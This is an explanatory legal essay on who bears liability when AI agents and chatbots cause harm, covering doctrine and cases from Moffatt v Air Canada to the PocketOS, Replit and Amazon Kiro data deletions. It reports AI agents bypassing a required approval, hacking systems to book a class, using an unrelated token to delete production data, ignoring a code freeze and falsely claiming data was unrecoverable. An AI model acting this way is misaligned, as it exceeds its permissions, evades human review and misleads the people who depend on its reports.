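# Whether companies can shift blame to their AI agents, and how the law responds

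## Who can be held responsible when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over several steps with little human review. It may read a database, send messages, change files or place orders, and most of today's agents use a large language model to choose the next step. When an agent causes a loss, the company that runs it may argue that the software acted on its own, or may blame the firm that sold it, the person who gave the instructions or the employee who should have been watching. Courts have decided few such disputes, so lawyers rely mostly on older law, namely contract and tort (civil wrongs other than breach of contract).

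Suppose a chain of garden centres uses an AI agent to manage its stock orders. A purchasing clerk tells the agent to clear out duplicate orders before the end of the quarter. The agent finds twelve orders with one supplier, a pottery, for the same pots in the same quantities. These are monthly deliveries, but the agent takes them for duplicates and lists them among sixty routine changes as "duplicates removed". A manager, whose job is to check such changes, approves the whole batch in under a minute, and the agent sends the cancellations. By then the pottery has made half of the pots, in the retailer's own colours, and it loses $400,000.

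Several parties contributed to the harm. The developer, the company behind the underlying model, chose the training data, ran the safety tests and built in whatever limits the model has, but it knows nothing about the flowerpot business. The vendor turned the model into a purchasing product by writing the standing instructions, choosing the tools the agent can use and designing the approval screen, which showed twelve cancellations as one line. The retailer is the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, and it issued the agent's credentials. It could have let the agent read orders but not cancel them, or required a phone call for any cancellation above $10,000. The clerk, as user, controlled the instruction, and the manager, as human supervisor, controlled the review as far as the screen allowed.

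Real supply chains are often longer. In 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, convened a working group of more than twenty people from the country's legal community. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) gives a working list of nine kinds of actor, including the makers of the tools that agents call and of the platforms on which vendors build. The group observed that developers have the most control over a model's basic behaviour but the least knowledge of how it will eventually be used. Actors further down the chain know more about the particular risk but have less control over the model. The pottery has neither that knowledge nor that control, and can only complain afterwards.

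### Blame, attribution and liability

People who ask who is "responsible" for the cancelled orders may mean public blame, attribution or liability. Public blame is the opinion of customers, newspapers and colleagues, and it follows no rules of evidence. Attribution is the legal step of treating an act as that of a particular person or company. The cancellations went out from the retailer's account, under credentials the retailer issued, and a court would ask whether they count as the retailer's own acts. Liability is the duty to pay for the harm.

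The party to whom the law attributes an AI agent's act may not be the one that pays for it or takes the public blame. If the retailer's contract with the pottery allows cancellation at thirty days' notice, a court may attribute every cancellation to the retailer and still award nothing for those that gave enough notice. If the vendor has given the retailer an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses), the vendor may end up paying for messages that nobody regards as the vendor's. The retailer may also persuade the gardening press that the computer was at fault and still owe the full $400,000. In banking, regulators look first to the board and senior managers when an AI system goes wrong, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*. This determines who must answer to the regulator, but not necessarily who pays the customer.

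### The basic doctrines

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Under current law, humans and companies are legal persons but AI systems are not, so someone harmed by an AI agent cannot sue it, and no court can order it to pay. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has worried about "liability gaps" in which no person is liable for what an AI system does. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), the Commission thought legal personality for AI was worth discussing, though perhaps premature for current systems.

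Despite its name, an AI agent is not a legal agent, because agency law requires both the principal, who is acted for, and the agent, who acts, to be persons. A clerk who orders pots for a retailer is therefore its legal agent, but software that orders them is not. Courts can still ask whether the retailer authorised what the software did. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to do so.

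Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, such as an employer's liability for a wrong an employee commits at work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of barristers, lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, concluded in a non-binding statement of July 2026 that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. However, if a retailer's clerk gives an AI system a careless instruction, the retailer may be vicariously liable for the clerk. A few duties also cannot be delegated to anyone else. A hospital that has such a duty to treat its patients safely is likely to be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it took care in adopting the tool.

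The pottery's simplest claim is for breach of contract. The retailer agreed to buy pots and then refused them, and the pottery need not prove that anyone was careless. But it cannot enforce the vendor's promises to the retailer, because in general only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

Without a contract, the pottery would have to rely on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It would have to show that the retailer owed it a duty of care, fell below the proper standard and so caused a foreseeable loss. American lawyers often express the standard of care through the Learned Hand test, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose that phoning before large cancellations costs the retailer $3,000 a year in staff time.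 If the agent has a 2% chance each year of making this $400,000 mistake, the expected loss is $8,000, so skipping the call is negligent. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is $2,000, and skipping the call is not negligent. But nobody has a good figure for *P*. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, accepts that the test is hard to apply to systems so complex and unpredictable. The pottery's claim would also be harder because courts are generally slower to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss than for injury.

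Under strict liability, a company is responsible for the harm its agent causes, however careful the company was. The usual comparison is with the keeper of a wild animal, who is liable if it escapes, however good the fence was. The pottery would need to prove only that the agent cancelled the orders and that the pottery lost money. No general rule of this kind covers AI agents. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that under English law, a loss that arises without fault usually stays with whoever suffered it, in this case the pottery. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. The Singapore group disagreed about whether strict liability should apply. Some members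 wanted to spare victims the work of tracing fault; others objected that strict liability would treat a company that had tested its agent like one that had not. The group included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, though they did not speak for their employers.

Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for harm from a defective product, so it would apply to the vendor or the developer but not the retailer. It would probably not help the pottery. The English rules impose strict liability only for death, injury and damage to private property, and probably only where the AI is part of a physical product. Lost sales caused by software meet neither condition. Herbosch notes that most harmful AI outputs stem from training, and that US courts usually treat such faults as design defects. The maker is then liable if it could reasonably have made the product safer, a test close to negligence.

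### Four directions in which to point

The retailer's boldest defence is to blame the AI agent itself. It could argue that the software is a separate actor, but Air Canada lost with a version of this argument over a chatbot. The argument fails because the software is not a legal person. A more careful lawyer would accept that the retailer is the right defendant but argue that the agent's conduct was so unexpected that no reasonable company would have guarded against it. This form of the autonomous-AI defence fits within ordinary negligence law and can succeed. The UKJT thought a developer or deployer was highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

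The retailer's best chance of shifting the loss is to blame the vendor. It can argue that the approval screen hid important information and that the product came with no limit on cancellations. This may not defeat the pottery's claim, since a contract between vendor and deployer does not bind outsiders. But the contract largely determines how the two companies divide the loss, and its indemnities, caps and disclaimers tend to favour whichever company had more bargaining power. Members of the Singapore group feared that every company in the chain would disclaim liability, leaving the end user to bear the risk. The vendor may in turn blame the developer, but it is less likely to succeed. Whittaker, who sat on the UKJT's expert group, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the UKJT thinks the maker of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable, whereas the developer of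 a general-purpose model mostly is not when others put it to unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

The retailer might instead blame the user, whose instruction was loose. She is its employee, so the retailer would usually still be vicariously liable. The argument is stronger when the user is an outsider, such as a customer running a shopping agent. Herbosch would hold users responsible in proportion to their ability to make an informed decision, so a doctor who knows a tool's error rate would have less excuse than a passenger in a driverless car. The Singapore group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user" for products sold to the general public, and doubted that such a person could watch a general-purpose agent all day.

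Blaming the human supervisor has the same legal weakness, since the manager is an employee too. The manager may lose their job without reducing what the retailer owes. The manager's check may also have been of little value. The Singapore group found that meaningful review becomes harder to sustain as agents get faster and their work more complex, and an agent may not wait for it. One member described a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

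The retailer might even blame the pottery if the pottery had ignored an automatic confirmation of the cancellations. In an English negligence claim, such contributory negligence can reduce the damages but not eliminate them.

### Why autonomy strains foreseeability and causation

The UKJT defines AI as a technology that is autonomous. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the features the UKJT had in mind: an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning, and little user control over the result. Unpredictability makes foreseeability harder to establish, and opacity does the same for causation.

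Courts limit negligence to harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated, so a great deal depends on how they describe the harm. The retailer will describe it narrowly and say that nobody could have guessed the agent would mistake a delivery schedule for a set of duplicates. The pottery will describe it broadly and say that an agent with the power to cancel orders cancelled the wrong ones. Existing law favours the pottery on this point. The Singapore group distinguished the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it came about, and noted that courts in general do not require anyone to have foreseen the manner. A company that runs a trading agent can certainly imagine that the agent will lose money, even though it may never imagine that the agent will steal from other people's accounts.

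The argument gets harder when the type of harm is new as well. In a hypothetical from the group's May 2026 paper, a woman asks her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The file with her details is offline for maintenance, so the agent hacks the cloud company that stores it, exposing other customers' documents. Arguably, no one could have foreseen such an escalation from booking restaurants. But this kind of harm does not stay unforeseeable for long. By August, Axios was reporting that an agent in Australia, whose user had asked it to get him into a sold-out fitness class, had allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class.

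Knowing that AI agents behave unpredictably does not make every harm they cause foreseeable. If it did, a defendant could be liable for anything. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) makes a narrower argument about American law. Abungu argues that agents are opaque and autonomous because developers chose performance over interpretability, and that it would be unfair to let developers use those traits to avoid liability. When judges decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, they should therefore accept broad categories of foreseeable harm, such as physical injury from a malfunctioning agent. The jury should consider the detailed facts later, when it decides whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. The developer's choice may be limited, since Abungu concedes that researchers cannot yet reliably interpret large neural networks, and the only alternative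 to an opaque agent may be no agent. But releasing an opaque agent is still a choice, as is giving it broad powers, such as the power to cancel orders of any size. Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so the ordinary rules still apply to other claims.

Causation is hard to prove. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's fault. A court might have to decide whether a clearer screen would have stopped a manager who approves sixty changes in under a minute, or whether a better instruction would have stopped the agent. The model, the product, the permissions and the prompt all contributed, and the companies that the pottery would be suing hold the evidence about most of them. The agent's written reasoning is also doubtful evidence, because the model produces it like any other text and it may not match what led to the action.

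Courts can get around some of the difficulty of proving fault and causation. English judges can find that a party "materially contributed" to a harm where several parties each breached a duty and no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical negligence, where a patient who lost a chance of recovery gets a share of the damages. If a proper limit on cancellations had a 30% chance of saving the orders, the pottery would recover 30% of its loss, or $120,000. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts may infer fault from events, as when a driverless car runs a red light. The cancellation of twelve live orders as duplicates would also support such an inference, although it is clearer evidence that something went wrong than of who was at fault. The European Union considered but did not adopt a rule that would have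 let courts presume a causal link once a victim had proved fault and harm.

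## Air Canada's chatbot and later rulings on what a company's AI says

What happened is easier to prove when the AI only produced words. The person complaining usually has a screenshot, and nobody has to work out how a model, a prompt and a set of permissions combined to cancel an order. That may be why much of the early case law concerns chatbots and search summaries. These only answer questions, so they are not AI agents in the strict sense. But agents also write to customers and suppliers, and a court deciding whether a company is responsible for its agent's messages would probably start from these rulings.

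### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced "bereavement fares" to people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the airline's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the same site that did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the refund within a week, and then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

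The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, the branch of negligence that deals with careless statements.

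A claimant must prove five things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed a duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and its employee had conceded that the answer was misleading. Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was a click away, but it did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. For the same reason, Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. On loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

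The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Two C$10 addition errors reduced the damages, which should have been C$670.88 on the ruling's own figures. The award was roughly what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been a binding promise. But the claim was not for breach of contract, so Moffatt did not have to show that the airline had agreed to anything.

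According to the ruling, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Taken literally, that would also excuse the airline for anything its call-centre staff told a customer. Rivers wrote that "in effect" Air Canada was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. In his view the chatbot was simply part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The ruling is now famous for the separate-entity argument, which commentators often attribute to Air Canada. The law firm summary McMillan's *A Word of Caution* presents it as the airline's defence, but the phrase is Rivers's own and the airline may never have made that argument.

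The case is a weak precedent because a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and because Air Canada defended itself badly. For example, the airline relied on its contract terms without filing a copy of them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a well-drafted clause would have protected it. Air Canada also gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and nothing in the ruling shows that a language model was involved. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools, and the step was very small if the chatbot was itself pre-programmed.

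### When the words are the company's own

A German company has since lost with a similar argument before a much more senior court. The company, Aesthetify, sells cosmetic treatments and is run by two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot on its website described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine and in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither holds the specialist qualification in plastic and aesthetic surgery, according to the judgment in OLG Hamm. After a consumer association objected, the company switched the chatbot off, corrected it and admitted the error, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports. But it would not sign a formal undertaking to stop, and the association sued under the law on unfair competition.

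On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted an injunction. ZWP online, a dental trade publication, reports that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial acts and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that this case and Moffatt may show courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what chatbots state on the companies' own sites. That describes Hamm fairly, since the association did not have to prove that a patient had believed the chatbot or that the company had been careless. It fits Moffatt less well, because Rivers applied the negligence test, although he inferred carelessness largely from the airline's failure to explain itself. The Hamm ruling is not final, as the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale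 Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

Aesthetify and Air Canada were answering questions about their own businesses, and each had the correct answer on file. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, mostly describe other people. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam", a term Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It said the shop was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The software had apparently confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other firms. One linked source was a law firm's warning about a different company, and it did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

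The two publishers complained to Google on 2 February, and three weeks later Google asked them for more information. In a judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

German courts can order anyone who directly interferes with another person's rights to stop, even if that person was not at fault. Search engine operators have to act only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation, because a search engine only helps people find pages that others have written. Google argued that this more lenient rule applied to it because the overviews merely displayed third parties' information.

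The court disagreed. Unlike a list of links, which points to statements on other pages, the overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and ended with advice for customers. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court held that the statements were Google's because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. It added that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting their authors, and that people could use the internet well without overviews, but hardly without search engines.

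The court also had a practical reason, which PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) counts among the three main grounds. The publishers could not sue the websites that Google had summarised, because those websites had never made the accusation. If Google were answerable only for obvious violations, the victim of a false statement that took some research to disprove would have no one to sue. The Law Commission worries about this "liability gap", which the Munich court closed by attributing the words to Google.

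The court treated the overview as Google's own statement for the purpose of liability. But when it weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation, it gave that freedom less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person had formed it. These positions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for a text that nobody there believes, but Google has reason to find the combination harsh.

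The ruling is interim, comes from a court of first instance and awards no damages. It may also turn out to be narrower than the headlines suggested. The judges left open whether a duty to check should arise only once someone complains, because the publishers had complained. Google told The Decoder that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the company planned to appeal.

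### Readers who know better

Google also argued in Munich that users can follow the links to check an overview, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court was willing to assume this was true, but a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused because others could disprove it. German courts already hold newspapers liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview was likewise complete in itself, and it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges also noted that overviews would be much less useful than Google claimed if readers had to check every one.

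A year earlier OpenAI had won in Georgia with an argument very similar to Google's. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. According to Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), after several failed attempts ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The accusation was made up, and Walters sued for defamation. In its *Opening Brief ISO MSJ* (2024), OpenAI argued first that nobody could reasonably have understood the output as stating actual facts about Walters. In May 2025 the court agreed and dismissed the case without a trial.

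The Georgia court asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have believed, and Riehl was unusually sceptical. He knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, and he had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings that it does. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had displayed messages in the same conversation saying that it could not open the link he had supplied and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl was also on the foundation's board, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) stresses his admission that he had not believed the accusation.

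Walters would have lost anyway. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's place would have done differently. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would produce falsehoods, and the court replied that this would amount to strict liability. He also conceded that he had suffered no loss. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance for others. He worries that if general disclaimers were enough, no defamation claim over a chatbot's output could succeed, and that a court that measures care by industry practice will tend to favour OpenAI, which largely sets that practice.

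The Munich judges considered an average member of the public glancing at a search page, while the Georgia judge considered one identified journalist who had checked the claim. The publishers also sought only an order to stop, for which German law requires no fault, whereas Walters had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Google would therefore quite possibly have won against Walters, and OpenAI would quite possibly have lost against the publishers. OpenAI's result in Munich would depend partly on whether the court accepted a prominent warning next to the text, which Google's overviews did not have.

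In defamation cases, a warning may also disadvantage someone who never sees it. Moffatt would at least have had the chance to read a notice that the chatbot might be wrong. Walters never agreed to ChatGPT's terms, and the warnings helped OpenAI only as evidence of what Riehl believed. They would have helped OpenAI less if Riehl had been more credulous or had been one of thousands of readers.

### A chatbot's promise and apparent authority

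Moffatt and Walters both concerned false statements of fact. In a case before the Hangzhou Internet Court in China, the chatbot had also made an offer. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer included a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot maintained its answer and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. After he produced the university's admissions information, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

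The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, legal agent or representative. The company had not used the model to set or communicate its own intentions. Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise. And the company had never outwardly shown that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

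The first of these reasons is somewhat suspect, because the same fact counted against Air Canada. Rivers and the Hangzhou court both reasoned that a chatbot is not a person in its own right, but Rivers concluded that its words were the airline's, while the court concluded that its promise was nobody's. Software's lack of legal personality cannot by itself explain both results. The other three reasons matter more, and they would not hold for a chatbot that an airline had installed to tell customers about refunds. The airline would be using the software to communicate its intentions, and its customers would have ordinary commercial reasons to believe the answers.

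Common-law courts have long asked similar questions about people who act for others. A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told it to do. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe it had that power. A shop that puts someone behind the till is normally bound by the prices that person quotes, even if head office has privately forbidden discounts. Because the belief must come from the principal's words or conduct, a legal agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it. Outsiders also cannot rely on apparent authority if they know, or have good reason to suspect, that the legal agent lacks actual authority.

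Strictly, the doctrine requires a legal agent, and whether software can be one is disputed, but the test is fairly easy to apply to a chatbot. Air Canada put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares, so a customer who believes its answer about fares does so because of what the airline did. If the chatbot offered a free flight every week for life, the customer ought to question whether the airline had authorised the offer. A statement such as "I am authorised to approve this refund" adds nothing if it comes only from the chatbot, but it matters a good deal if the company has labelled the chatbot "refunds desk".

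Suppose the garden-centre chain's agent has ordered pots from the pottery every month for a year, and the retailer has always paid. The retailer then sets an internal limit of $10,000 per order, but through some fault the agent places one for $25,000. The pottery has good reason to start work, given the past payments and because nobody has mentioned a limit. If the retailer had told its suppliers in writing that orders above $10,000 needed a manager's signature, the pottery would have little ground for complaint if the retailer refused to pay. If the agent offered to buy the pottery business, the owner should check with the retailer before relying on the offer, because it would be so unlike the agent's usual orders.

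Liang also had a claim in tort, which failed. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. It expected the company to keep illegal content out, warn users conspicuously that answers might be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. Liang could not show that he had missed an application or lost any money. Neither side appealed, and Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes the judgment as final.

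### Why some defendants won

A person who relies on an automated message can lose even without having had a warning, as Mr Pintarich did in an Australian case. He owed tax and had been asking the tax office to waive the interest on it. A tax officer entered some details into a system for producing standard letters, and the resulting letter said the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid on time, and the tax office then told him that he still owed most of the interest.

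In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter looked like a decision to waive the interest, but no official had reached one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology as officials leave more decisions to automated systems. He thought an official should not be able to send out something in the form of a decision and later deny that it was one.

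On the majority's view, the less attention an official pays to an automated letter, the easier it is for the office to disown it. A company would struggle to use the same argument, because in contract law the letter's meaning depends mainly on how a reasonable recipient would understand it, not on what the sender was thinking. Pintarich lost because his case fell under public law. A statute gave certain officials the power to waive interest, and the judges asked whether one of them had used it. Courts are reluctant to let a citizen's reliance on a letter replace a decision that Parliament has assigned to an official.

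Much of the outcome therefore depends on the type of claim, regardless of how the software works. Moffatt had to show that he relied on the chatbot's answer when he bought his tickets, but the consumer association in Hamm did not have to show reliance. Liang would have had a stronger case if he had shown that he missed a deadline because of the invented campus, but he would still have had to overcome the company's warnings and show that it was at fault. If Air Canada's chatbot had carried a notice that answers might be inaccurate, the airline would have had a better argument that Moffatt's reliance was unreasonable. I doubt the argument would have been very good, and a tribunal might doubt it too, because a company that invites customers to ask about its fares can hardly expect them to disregard the replies.

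The subject of the AI's statements also matters. Air Canada and Aesthetify used their chatbots to tell their own customers about their own services, and could have checked the answers against facts they already had. OpenAI had no accurate record of every American lawsuit to check ChatGPT against, and the Hangzhou company had no list of every university's campuses. Google falls in between. It knew nothing about the publishers, but it had the pages the overview was supposed to come from, and the Munich judges thought it reasonable to expect Google to compare the two.

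### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract

In all these cases, a person read what the software produced. When programs trade with each other, a contract can form without anyone reading anything, and a court may still have to decide what the parties knew. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the platform off from outside market prices, and most of the usual offers disappeared. The platform then began selling off the positions of some customers who had borrowed to trade, and accepted the only offers left. These included B2C2's offer to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's programmer had set this fallback price for times when market data ran short.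 Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible.

Quoine answered that the contracts were void for mistake. A party can escape a contract on this ground if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. But a program made B2C2's trades, and nobody there was watching when they went through. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had expected it to trade at such prices only with someone who was making a mistake, and whether he had meant to profit from that. He had done neither, so B2C2 won the contract claim. Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any such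 trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a program that does exactly what its author wrote, as the trial judge pointed out B2C2's did. It suits an AI agent much less well. Suppose the pottery's price list shows $4 per hundred pots instead of $4 per pot, and the retailer's agent, told to look for bargains, orders 50,000. No programmer chose that price, the developer's engineers have never heard of the pottery, and the clerk who wrote the instruction was away when the agent placed the order. If a court looks for a person who knew of the mistake, it will find nobody, and the retailer will keep its pots for $2,000. If it follows Lord Mance and asks what a sensible buyer would have realised on seeing the order, the pottery can probably get out of the contract.

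## Agents that deleted data, and whom the companies blamed

When an AI agent destroys something, a company usually gives the first account of who was at fault, in a social media post or press statement. Companies do not make these statements under oath, and often publish them before anyone knows the full facts. The statements still matter because a court may later use a company's public admissions against it, and because they show whom companies choose to blame outside court.

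### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small firm that makes software for car-rental companies to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent looked for another and found an API token (in effect a password for software) in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, deleting the storage volume that held the live database and backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

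On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about thirty hours after the deletion. In it he mostly blames two suppliers, Cursor and Railway, though the title makes the AI sound like the culprit. He complained that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that a Railway token he had created only to manage web domains could also delete live data. He put off discussing the responsibility of the model's developer. He conceded little about his own company, which he said would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. He had also contacted a lawyer.

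Railway's chief executive first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's fuller explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a title that places the problem with the customer's AI. He wrote that the request included a valid token, so Railway's system carried it out like any other. Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available. But he admitted that the process for creating a token did not make this choice of access obvious. He also admitted that Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the route the agent took had no delay. Railway has since added one.

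The dispute cooled quickly after Railway recovered Crane's data. His first post had advised readers to reconsider using Railway, but on 27 April he wrote that he had "always LOVED" its tools, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The site had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

### A vendor that accepted the blame

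Replit, which sells a coding agent to people who may not know how to program, had faced a similar complaint in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database. Codenotary's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports the loss of records for 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings in capital letters that the agent had ignored.

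In his first public explanation, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "Replit goes rogue". Replit is the name of both the company and its product, so this blamed both. The Stack reports that he also acknowledged that Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and asked how anyone could use it for live work if it ignored orders.

Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began separating test databases from live ones and, as Fortune (2025) reported, started work on a mode in which the agent could plan changes without making them. Masad attributed the deletion to the agent but treated it as Replit's failure. He could have pointed out that Lemkin was letting an experimental product work on real business records.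 SaaStr itself asked "Our fault?" and explained that it had never imagined the preview and development versions would share one database. But a vendor whose customers cannot read code cannot easily blame them for not checking it, and refunding one well-known customer costs the vendor little.

Here too, the earliest statements overstated the permanent damage. The agent had told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, and he repeated this in public before finding that he could.

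### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon defended its AI and blamed the person using it. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), first published in the Financial Times, reports that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A service that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Employees said the agents had the same permissions as the engineers running them, and that nobody had required the usual second approval.

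Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had wider permissions than expected. Amazon repeated the point in a public rebuttal, saying that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any tool or none. It had also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

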